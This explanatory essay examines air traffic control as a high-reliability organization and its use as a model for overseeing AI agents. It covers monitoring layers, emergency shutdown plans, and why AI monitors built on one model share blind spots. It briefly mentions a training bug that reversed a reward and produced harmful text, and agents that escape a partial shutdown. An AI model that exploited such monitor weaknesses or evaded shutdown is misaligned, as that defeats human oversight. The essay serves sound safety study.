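# Air traffic control as a high-reliability organization and a model for AI oversight

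## What the Berkeley researchers found in air traffic control

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs a hazardous technology at high capacity and almost never has a serious failure. The term comes from social scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, who began observing such organizations at work in the mid-1980s. One of their cases was the US air traffic control system, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this research when they discuss AI oversight, which means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. Most cite a five-point summary from 1999, which leaves out much of what the researchers saw controllers do.

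### The puzzle

When the project began, the sociologist Charles Perrow had recently given strong reasons to expect disasters. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part can spread to others before anyone can step in. In this theory, known as normal accident theory, "normal" means inevitable rather than frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow wrote. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* recounts how four failures coincided at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators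 followed their training, and over half the reactor core melted.

The theory also holds that tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But complexity requires decentralized authority, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organization to be both centralized and decentralized.

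The Berkeley group started from organizations that seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps; Karlene Roberts, a professor of organizational behaviour; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. According to Bourrier's *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), La Porte and Perrow had sat on the same commission after Three Mile Island. The group accepted much of Perrow's reasoning. The organization theory of the day implied that anyone working under such conditions would fail sooner or later, but some organizations were doing far better than the theory predicted.

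Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists three field sites: the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. The research began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three concluded that they faced much the same challenges. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they require the researcher to know roughly what goes on already, so the group observed the work instead. On the carriers, three senior researchers made trips of five to ten days over three years. Bourrier found hardly any comparable description of the fieldwork elsewhere, so it is hard to judge how many hours of observation the air traffic findings are based on.

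The group also chose its sites because they were already reliable, and Roberts concedes that most research in the field still picks its cases this way. Researchers can use such a sample to learn what reliable organizations do, but they cannot determine which habits produce the reliability without comparing these organizations with less reliable ones.

A good record in air traffic control counts less against Perrow's theory than an equally good record at a nuclear plant would. Perrow had already written that better organization and "technological fixes" had reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control, and later credited separation rules and narrow routes with loosening the system further. La Porte (1988) partly agreed, classing air traffic control in *The United States Air Traffic System* as "relatively disjointed" compared with railways, telephone networks and power grids.

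### How a control centre works

*The National Airspace System* (1982), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a single national network of airports, airways and control facilities shared by commercial, private and military aircraft. Towers handle take-offs and landings. Regional control centres handle the flight in between, and each centre divides its airspace into sectors, with one controller or small team responsible for each.

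In a busy sector, two people share the work. The radar controller watches the screen and talks to the pilots, while the associate controller keeps the flight plans in order and speaks with neighbouring sectors by telephone. In the 1980s they also had a rack of flight strips in front of them, paper slips that each listed one aircraft's call sign, route, altitude and expected times. The strips are older than radar. La Porte writes that controllers in the late 1930s tracked every aircraft by strip and kept aircraft at least ten minutes or ten miles apart. Controllers kept using strips after radar arrived, so if a screen went dark, the team could still see which aircraft were in the sector and where each ought to be, and could carry on with wider gaps.

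The central rule is separation, the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. La Porte gives it as five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height, with three miles allowed near airports in some conditions. Losing separation counts as a failure even if the two aircraft never come near a collision. The FAA treated the standard as absolute, and by La Porte's account, a controller who lost separation three times in a career lost the job. The FAA also pressed controllers to fit in as much traffic as possible, with gaps only just above the legal minimum. When the two aims conflicted, controllers had to "give first priority to separating aircraft" and use good judgment in ranking everything else, under the FAA order quoted in the National Research Council's *Systems Management* (1997).

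As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller hands it off by offering it to the next controller. The pilot changes to the new radio frequency only after the next controller accepts. The first controller remains responsible for the aircraft until then, so one identifiable person is responsible for it at every moment of the flight.

Flow control protects the sectors from overload by limiting how much traffic enters a region. The FAA opened a central flow control unit at its Washington headquarters in 1970. Each day, staff worked out how much traffic the system could carry and used telephones and teletypewriters to hold traffic back from areas whose capacity had dropped. The unit became vital in 1981, when the government fired 11,400 striking controllers. La Porte's tables show the yearly number of aircraft handled falling from 73.5 million in 1980 to 64.3 million in 1982. A recession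 accounts for some of that drop, but the FAA was also admitting less traffic than airlines wanted to fly, because it no longer had enough controllers to keep the aircraft separated.

### The safety record

The fullest account of the air traffic fieldwork is a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. They report over 75 million aircraft handlings a year for five years, with no midair collision when both aircraft were under positive radar control.

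A handling is one aircraft controlled by one facility, so a single flight adds to the count at take-off, at landing and in the centres along the way. There were therefore far fewer flights than handlings. The figure fits the later 1980s better than the earlier years, since La Porte's tables show 64 to 75 million a year between 1981 and 1985.

An aircraft is under positive radar control when a controller has identified it on the screen, is in radio contact with its pilot and directs its path. This was compulsory for all aircraft above 18,000 feet, a requirement that grew out of collisions. In June 1956 two airliners flying in clear weather left their normal routes to show passengers the Grand Canyon and struck each other, killing 128 people. More accidents followed in 1958. Regulators then brought the main high-altitude airways under control whatever the weather, and later lowered the altitude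 above which control was compulsory from 24,000 to 18,000 feet. Air traffic control had thus learned a good deal from its disasters in the three decades before the Berkeley group arrived, even though they were too deadly to rely on as a way of learning.

The words "both aircraft" limit the record to traffic that controllers could see, speak to and direct, which leaves out a real danger. In August 1986 a private plane that had entered restricted airspace without clearance collided with an Aeromexico jet over Los Angeles. *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986) recorded that the accident reopened public argument about whether the control system could cope. La Porte reports that controllers generally regarded pilots outside their direct control as the main source of safety problems, above all unidentified aircraft that suddenly appear on the screen.

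Even for that traffic, controllers share the credit, because La Porte's analysis assumed very reliable aircraft and very skilled pilots. The controllers' record is still impressive. Between 1945 and 1980, the number of aircraft handled grew about thirteenfold while the agency's staff grew about fivefold, and in 1980 controllers completed 73 million handlings without a midair collision.

### A busy morning

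La Porte and Consolini describe how work in a sector changes as morning traffic builds. Before 6:30 one person runs it alone, watching the screen, talking to the few pilots on the frequency and managing the flight strips. By 7:00 two people share the job, one as radar controller and the other as associate. As the load nears 22 to 25 aircraft, a third controller joins as another "pair of eyes". This person's only job is to look at the same picture and point out anything the other two might miss. Then a supervisor comes over to watch, and seldom gives a command.

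In the control centre, help arrives as the traffic does, rather than after somebody has fallen behind and asked for it, as in most offices. The radar controller also goes on making the decisions when a superior is present at a tense moment, although in most hierarchies those decisions would move upward. This is because the controller has the current picture of the traffic and a newcomer of any rank does not. La Porte had remarked earlier that rails hold a railway together, while an airway exists largely as a mental picture shared by thousands of controllers and pilots. To take over a sector at its peak, a supervisor would first have to build that picture, and there is no time to do so.

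Their second example is a shift of wind at San Francisco. Aircraft land and take off into the wind, so when it changes direction, controllers have to redirect arriving and departing traffic, with many aircraft already on their way in. Controllers in neighbouring sectors must make the change together, or some will send aircraft where others no longer expect them. The work becomes much harder for a while, even though nothing has broken and no one has made a mistake. The staff move out of their routine pattern, as they do when the morning rush builds.

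### Three operating modes

From such observations La Porte and Consolini described three operating modes, patterns of authority between which the same staff switch.

In the routine mode, the only one a visitor would see on a quiet afternoon, authority follows rank. Supervisors assign positions, standard procedures govern nearly every action, and the centre is visibly a federal bureaucracy.

When traffic peaks or conditions change, the high-tempo mode appears, and authority follows skill. The National Research Council panel, summarizing La Porte's work, described how co-workers spontaneously recognize whoever has the abilities the situation demands, and that person leads the task regardless of formal position. Formal rank remains available, but people stop relying on it. Supervisors monitor the decisions others make and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. Roberts, listing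 the project's early findings, called this managing by exception.

The emergency mode covers events such as an aircraft in distress or an equipment failure. Authority then comes from a rehearsed plan that assigns each person's duties. On a recognized signal, staff take up those duties without debating who is in charge.

The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma was that an organization need not be centralized and decentralized at the same moment if it can change from one to the other and back within an hour. The answer is clever but incomplete. The switch to high tempo works because everyone can anticipate the load. The morning rush comes every day, and the wind at San Francisco shifts often enough to be familiar. Perrow's accidents begin with faults that nobody has yet recognized, so a team would not know to switch.

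Redundancy runs through all three modes. The word means having more than one person, tool or channel able to do a task or catch an error in it. The strips can stand in for the radar. The associate can hear the radar controller issue an instruction and notice that it conflicts with a strip. At peak load the third controller and the supervisor add two more chances to catch the same slip. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, described this feature of the high-tempo mode as "constant redundant oversight" by management. The carriers had a counterpart in what Roberts calls a buddy system, in which a second crew member observes what the first one does. (Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan would later argue that redundancy can do harm of its own.)

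The monitoring is also continuous. The extra people watch the live screen, while an instruction can still be corrected and two aircraft are still many miles apart. They have done the job themselves and know it as well as the person they are watching. They are also there to help. If controllers thought the supervisor at their shoulder was inspecting them, they would have a reason to hide trouble just when somebody should hear about it.

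### The conditions, and what the authors did not offer

La Porte and Consolini tied these practices to conditions that few organizations have. Everyone involved agrees on the goals, staff understand the technology well, and resources are ample. The public and its representatives watch closely and object at once when something goes wrong.

According to La Porte's history, up to 1980 Congress had never cut an FAA request for money to run air traffic control. Unlike most regulators and funders, its members depended on the service for their own lives, since they flew constantly between Washington and their constituencies, often through an airport the FAA managed. After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a plane crash in 1935, Congress turned its attention to air traffic control and modernization sped up.

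The condition of "ample resources" fits the history least well. La Porte reports that during the 1960s budgets and staffing stayed nearly level while traffic grew, and that margins for error shrank and working conditions worsened until controllers organized a union. By the late 1980s the workforce was again at or near full capacity. The high-tempo mode needs a third and a fourth person free to walk over and look at somebody else's screen, so a centre with nobody to spare cannot use it, however good its culture.

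The Berkeley pattern is evidently not the only way to run a hazardous technology safely. Bourrier studied a French nuclear plant with an impressive safety record whose managers barely acknowledged their workers' skills. The workers filled the gaps in the written procedures themselves and guarded the autonomy this gave them.

La Porte and Consolini presented their findings as anomalies, things that should not have worked according to organization theory but did. They wanted to improve the theory, not to give managers a method to follow. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there," Rochlin wrote, in a passage that Bourrier quotes. Rochlin also disliked the label "high-reliability organization" because it suggested that an organization had met a fixed standard of performance, and preferred "reliability-seeking".

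### From fieldwork to five principles

The recipe came from another direction. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who had joined the Berkeley project from the University of Texas, published a synthesis of HRO research with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld in 1999. By then the field included many organizations besides the original three. Where La Porte and Consolini had catalogued the conditions of reliable organizations, as The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* puts the contrast, the 1999 paper asked what people in them do from moment to moment. Its authors named the result "collective mindfulness" and divided it into five principles:

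- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat small errors as possible signs of a larger fault.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they distrust the first easy explanation of what they see.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep a current picture of the work at the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they prepare to contain and recover from errors they failed to prevent.
- **Deference to expertise:** decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

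In 1999 the fifth principle was called "underspecification of structures". The version that spread is the one Ellis gives in *Weick's understanding of mindfulness*. In a later book with Sutcliffe, Weick (2007) reversed all five principles to describe troubled organizations, in which small failures pass unnoticed and experts give way to authorities. In that form the principles apply to almost any business, as Weick and Sutcliffe intended.

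The listed principles reflect some control room practices. The supervisor who stands back while a controller works 25 aircraft is deferring to expertise, and having a third person watch is a way of staying sensitive to operations. But the principles describe attitudes and habits of attention. They do not mention that letting aircraft get closer than a minimum distance counts as failure, that a transfer of responsibility takes effect only when the receiver accepts it, or that an office in Washington can keep aircraft on the ground.

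## The case for air traffic control as a model for AI oversight

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made an early version of the case in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that powerful technology magnifies mistakes, just as a furious man can do far more damage with a machine gun than with his fists. AI will magnify its users' errors as well as its own. Because a human organization always deploys the AI, the people and the software have to be reliable together. Dietterich concluded that in high-risk uses, this combination must work as an HRO.

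The software's designers are responsible for part of the job. An AI system should check its own behaviour and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that a critical error in one does not determine the outcome. It should also keep an estimate of its own knowledge and that of each person working with it, so that it can send a problem to the person best able to handle it.

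Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot reach high reliability. The South Wales police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all its alarms. Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a system safely if a person checked every alarm and somebody looked for patterns in the errors. But an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing a person who may be armed, has no time to check an alarm, and it is hard to see how any organization could make up for that.

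The most ambitious proposal is for the AI to monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and fading attention, with the power to halt operations when it finds them. This fits air traffic control badly, because the extra people watching in a busy control room are there to help, whereas software that checks controllers for overconfidence would seem to them much more like an inspector.

The paper names nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid as the organizations the Berkeley group studied, but leaves out air traffic control. Dietterich lists air traffic control first in his slides on the same theme, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

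The slides also show that the separation rule gives controllers a clear sign that things nearly went wrong, which most users of AI would need to build for themselves. Dietterich defines a near miss for AI in general by what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. Starting from the state *s* that a system has reached, one goes back a few steps, changes the earlier state or action a little, and works out the state *s′* that would have followed. If U(*s′*) ≪ U(*s*), where U measures how good a state is, the system only just avoided something much worse. The calculation requires a causal model of the system and its surroundings, and Dietterich called the problem under-studied.

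The US Navy set a precedent for applying HRO practices to the use of an automated system. It adopted them on its cruisers equipped with the Aegis ship defence system after one of these, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Dietterich takes this account from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* and gives no figures on how much the change helped.

### How the idea spread

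Other writers on AI drew on the same literature, and a few cited the air traffic studies themselves. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) cite a 1989 paper by Roberts when they list the FAA's air traffic control system among organizations with strong records in hazardous work. They hoped that someone might one day turn the findings into quantitative principles for several parties who share control of AI systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes from Weick a list of traits that includes redundancy, decentralized decisions and training by simulation. This list fits air traffic control more closely than the five principles do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites an essay by La Porte that describes HROs in its title as "Unlikely, Demanding, and At Risk".

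In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) list air traffic control, nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers as hazardous systems that some organizations run without catastrophe. They argue that how organizations are run matters especially for AI, because the technology is unreliable and even its makers understand it poorly. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers tidying code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight and nobody stopped it, whereas a control centre would have had someone watching. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the habits of high-reliability organizations, such as studying every near miss, but warn that these are "not a panacea", because AI will bring risks that existing practice does not cover.

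More recent papers apply the five principles to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) suggests a design change for each principle in agents that write code. The agent earns its highest reward only when the whole program runs (preoccupation with failure), and it has to execute a change before committing it (reluctance to simplify). Several agents debate the critical parts of the code (sensitivity to operations), and a separate agent finds and fixes bugs (resilience). A subordinate agent may refuse an instruction from the lead agent if the task is unsafe or the subordinate lacks the right tools (deference to expertise).

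*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches its own design to the same list, and treats a consensus among several AI outputs as deference to expertise. That comparison is a stretch, because the people around a busy radar controller leave decisions about an aircraft to the controller instead of voting on them. Both papers also apply the principles mainly to how agents check one another. They offer much less to the people who watch the agents, although *The Six Sigma Agent* calls human oversight "essential".

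Other papers borrow more from safety engineering than from the study of organizations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its measures from fields such as flight software, where a good average is not enough if results vary widely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points to commercial aviation, whose designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics that would make such a number meaningful. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

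### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of what the human overseers should do. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It responds in part to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means an organization has assigned the job to particular people and trained them for it. At the least, those people should be able to take over when the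 AI fails. It is harder to catch its errors while it appears to be working, and harder still to combine people and AI so that they do better together than either does alone.

Oversight has at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch individual outputs and halt, change or override them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers and other specialists study the system's behaviour over many cases, and redesign or retrain it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. People in each layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and checking the effects. If they cannot deal with a risk, they pass it to another layer.

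Oversight can fail because overseers lack the right information, overlook it, or misinterpret it. Even if they understand the problem, they may lack the authority to act or have no way to intervene in time.

Members of the group tested the framework by filling in a template for four fields, including air traffic control. In that example, the AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends routes that avoid them. It works under time pressure because aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

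Controllers and their supervisors make up the real-time layer. They oversee the AI as part of their ordinary work, because deciding whether to accept a recommendation is itself oversight. Controllers compare the software's output with the radar, the flight strips and reports from ground staff. They can accept a recommendation, adjust it, override it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or switch off the function and return to manual procedures. Supervisors monitor the load across several sectors, splitting those that are too busy and merging quiet ones. According to the appendix, the two main dangers are workload and confusion over whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible.

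In the systemic layer, experienced controllers look for errors that recur across sectors, safety engineers trace the causes, and developers study logs of accepted and rejected recommendations before retraining a model. They review trends weekly or monthly but can act at once after a serious incident, for instance by switching to a backup system. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. In the compliance layer, auditors and safety officers who are separate from operations can demand evidence, order a review, or suspend a system or a person. Many organizations also have basic equipment that does just enough to land every aircraft if the main control systems become unusable.

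Gaube and colleagues do not cite the Berkeley studies or any work by La Porte, Roberts, Rochlin, Weick or Perrow. They rely more on research into how people use automation, yet they identified several of the same features, including shared responsibility, continuous watching and a simple fallback. This gives the Berkeley account only a little independent support, because both groups were describing the same industry.

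The layers are quite different from La Porte's operating modes. Each layer has its own group of people and its own timescale, from seconds in the control room to months in an audit, while the same people switch between the modes. An organization could use both. The modes describe how a real-time team reorganizes as its load grows, and the template says little about this beyond splitting sectors. The systemic layer adds people whose job is to change the machine, a role the modes don't include.

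### A busy hour at an invented company

Suppose an online retailer uses 300 AI agents to answer complaints, issue refunds and order replacements. It divides them into six groups of 50, and one person oversees each group, as one controller may be responsible for a sector. The company counts any refund without a warehouse record of the return as a failure, even if the customer turns out to be honest. This rule is its equivalent of separation between aircraft, and it lets the overseers react before the company has lost much money.

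On the morning of a sale, complaints start to climb at nine. When the load on a group of agents passes a set number, a second person sits down beside the overseer without waiting to be asked, and at a higher number a third does too. At 9:40 the third person notices that agents in group four are refunding goods that customers still have at home, which the overseer had missed. La Porte and Consolini saw the same extra "pair of eyes" in air traffic control during the morning rush. A supervisor has also come over, but lets the overseer decide, because the overseer has followed the group since nine and knows its state best.

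The overseer then uses flow control, asking a central desk to hold new complaints for group four in a queue. The desk also limits the total going to the other five groups so that they do not become overloaded in turn. Flow control is easier for the retailer than for the FAA because complaints, unlike aircraft in flight, can wait an hour.

That leaves 80 complaints that the agents have already begun. A team that knows the refund system takes them over one at a time, and each case stays with the first team until somebody on the second accepts it, as in a handoff between sectors. The retailer needs a list of open cases that does not depend on the agents' own records, just as controllers had paper strips in case the radar failed. The second team also needs time to read each case. Dietterich gives the example of Colgan Air flight 3407, whose autopilot had been compensating for ice without the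 pilots' knowledge. When it handed back control, the pilots did not understand the situation, and the aircraft crashed.

At ten the same fault appears in two more groups. The overseer calls an emergency stop, and the staff begin their rehearsed duties. One blocks the agents' access to payments, another freezes pending orders and a third posts a notice for customers. The plan for this emergency mode has to cover even agents that are working properly. Critch and Krueger warn that if a shutdown misses a few AI systems in a group, those still running may become dangerous. They compare this to a pilot who takes off while the world's air traffic controllers are on strike. If the retailer stopped only the refund agents, the ordering agents might keep sending out replacements that nobody was checking. The plan therefore stops both, and a few people handle urgent cases by hand.

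During that hour, nobody had to know why the agents went wrong. This is perhaps the best argument for the model, given how poorly people understand AI systems. A controller can likewise keep other traffic away from an aircraft that is off course without knowing what is happening in its cockpit. The example assumes that a person can follow what 50 agents are doing, which is one of the points in dispute.

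### AI inside air traffic control

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tests AI agents on the work of air traffic controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees under rules from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. An agent can practise on about 30 simulated exercises before taking three half-hour tests that it has not seen before. Instructors write a report on each test, and a certified assessor gives the final grades. The grades cover safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not radio communication or the human side of the job.

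Two agents took the tests in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its designers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient safe paths. Falcon was graded satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not graded satisfactory in any category. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory in every category except safety. Hawk is a decision tree, so its grades don't show what the most capable AI systems could do.

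The assessor held Hawk to a strict safety standard. Hawk maintained separation throughout, but the assessor faulted it for giving one unsafe instruction and failing six times to "ensure" separation. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart with no further input from the controller, even if the weather changed or a pilot responded slowly. People who oversee AI could adopt the same standard and mark an agent down for a risky plan that happened to end well.

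Carvell and colleagues also report that no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. Existing tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not suggest what to do. If they are right, controllers do not yet receive the kind of recommendations that they accept or reject in the appendix by Gaube and colleagues. The technology is moving in that direction. Rose (2026) reports in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the company Air Space Intelligence is building new AI software for the FAA in the United States.

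Using AI in air traffic control differs from using air traffic control as a model for AI oversight. The Bluebird researchers want to know whether software can do a controller's job, while supporters of the model want the people who watch AI to organize themselves as controllers do. Even if Hawk passed every test, that would not show that the retailer's overseers would benefit from a third pair of eyes. They might benefit a good deal even if no machine ever directed an aircraft.

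A field study linked to Bluebird comes closest to both questions. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter (2025) studies British air traffic control firsthand, much as the Berkeley group studied the American system, to learn how controllers come to trust their tools and one another. Procter argues that research on trustworthy AI usually overlooks how people already handle problems of trust in their everyday work.

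## The case against the model

Some critics doubt that research on high-reliability organizations explains why air traffic control is safe. Others accept the explanation but doubt that it applies to AI, because people who oversee AI systems lack much of what makes a controller's job possible.

### When more watchers make things worse

The staff of a busy sector rely on redundancy, so that one person can catch what another missed. Perrow thought redundancy could cause accidents as well as prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* he cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, on common-cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Hagen blamed these failures on complexity, much of which engineers had added to prevent them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi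 demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Redundancy can also hide faults. When a backup takes over silently, operators carry on with one fewer safeguard than they think they have.

Scott Sagan extended the argument to people. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and found that Perrow's fit the evidence better. His later article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, responded to calls after September 2001 for more guards at American nuclear sites, warning that adding guards could make the sites less secure. A new guard might be working with terrorists, and a single insider can undo the work of all the others. Each guard may also become less alert, trusting colleagues to keep watch.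 Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security force. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure.

Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that numbers also help against insiders. A larger force can keep two people at every critical post, which a small one may not have enough people to do, so a traitor always has a partner watching. The control room also has some protection against slacking, because the third controller at a busy screen, whose only job is to catch mistakes, can hardly assume that somebody else is doing it.

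### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

How much extra monitors help depends on how often they miss the same errors. Suppose the online retailer's agents make 10,000 wrong refunds a year, and each of its three monitors misses 10% of them. If the monitors fail independently, all three will miss 0.1% of the errors (10% × 10% × 10%), or 10 refunds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone lets through 1% of the errors. Each monitor also misses another 9% of the errors independently, so the share that gets past all three is 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%. The retailer now misses 107 wrong refunds instead of 10, although each monitor is as good as before. A fourth monitor of the same kind would only reduce that to 101, while halving the shared misses would reduce it to 59. If half of each monitor's misses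 had a shared cause, 501 wrong refunds would get past all three.

AI monitors built from similar models probably share many causes of failure. If all three run on one language model, they have the same training and blind spots, so a refund request worded to mislead one will often mislead the others. If the agents also run on that model, the monitors may accept the same reasoning that led an agent to make a mistake. A consensus among AI outputs, as in *The Six Sigma Agent*, gives little protection against a mistake that all of them make. The retailer could estimate the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many get past every monitor. Without such a test, it would be multiplying assumed probabilities. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this habit gives organizations a false sense of control.

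Control centres made their safeguards partly independent of one another by using different kinds. The third controller looks at the same screen as the other two, so a radar fault could mislead all three, but the paper strips did not depend on the radar.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the name "high-reliability organization" is itself a mistake, because reliability and safety are different properties. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can turn out its product reliably for years while poisoning its neighbours. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced brief false signals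 as they unfolded, as was normal. The software registered these signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt that authority should always go to the person on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing. This is nearly always safe because there is usually little other traffic. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to avoid the danger they could see, but they could not see the whole airport. Leveson and colleagues think local decisions are safe only if the person making them has information about the whole system, or if designers have made sure that those decisions cannot do harm elsewhere.

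In air traffic control, reliability is fairly close to safety because the main specification is a safety rule. A controller who reliably keeps aircraft five miles apart is preventing collisions. The objection has more force against AI, where developers often specify something other than a safety rule. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected patients for extra medical care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients in the United States spent less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Another reviewer checking its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

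### How hard a case air traffic control was

In Perrow's theory, accidents are inevitable only in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is neither, and that it is safe "precisely because" its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Sectors affect one another mainly through handoffs, which follow a fixed form. Wide gaps between aircraft give controllers time to correct their mistakes, and rules keep different kinds of traffic in different airspace. Dulac and colleagues conclude that air traffic control's good safety record supports Perrow's theory.

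Perrow thought better organization had made air traffic control less tightly coupled, but his encyclopedia entry lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among the systems his theory covers. He also admitted in a footnote that the classification might be circular. If air traffic control has few accidents, that "'must' mean it is not highly complex and tightly coupled", and the analyst then looks for evidence to fit. If analysts reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no evidence could disprove the theory. Leveson and colleagues avoid this problem by judging coupling from the system's design, and they reach the same conclusion about air traffic control as Perrow's book.

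Bourrier recounts that La Porte, in a 1994 reply to Sagan, called the HRO work a follow-up to Perrow's theory and denied that the two were rivals. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, explain how they might fit together: Perrow's conditions are real, but accidents happen less often than those conditions imply, and HRO research tries to explain the difference. They also cite Weick's view that complexity and coupling vary with the situation. If so, a sector with 25 aircraft and gaps just above the minimum is more tightly coupled than the same sector in light traffic at dawn.

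For anyone who wants to copy air traffic control, the dispute matters less than it appears, because the Berkeley group also described the sectors, handoffs and separation rules that Leveson and colleagues credit, and people could build equivalents around AI systems. But much of the credit for safety then goes to rules and airspace design, which the five principles leave out.

### Cases chosen for their success

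The Berkeley group studied organizations that were already reliable, and Dulac and colleagues add that the test for belonging to this class was too easy. Roberts had counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. A hazardous operation could conceivably fail at any second, so nearly any such organization that is still operating would pass. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings are fairly dangerous. Perrow charged that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

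Bourrier's history provides part of an answer. The Berkeley researchers chose their cases deliberately, for features they expected such organizations to have, and never meant them as a representative sample. If a theory implies that nobody can do something for long, a few organizations that do it are reason enough to look closer. Accident research has a selection problem too. Perrow points out in his entry that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and no one visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. The Berkeley researchers at least studied places that had not had a disaster.

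So the objection barely weakens their claim that organization theory had missed something. It is much more serious for writers who prescribe the practices, for AI or anything else, because they need evidence that the practices caused the safety.

### What a controller has and an AI overseer lacks

Even a correct account of air traffic control might not apply to AI. Controllers direct trained pilots who want to stay clear of other aircraft because their lives depend on it. AI agents usually follow instructions, but a mistake in training can make a model do the opposite of what its makers want, as happened when OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward. An overseer therefore has less reason to expect cooperation from an agent than a controller has from a pilot.

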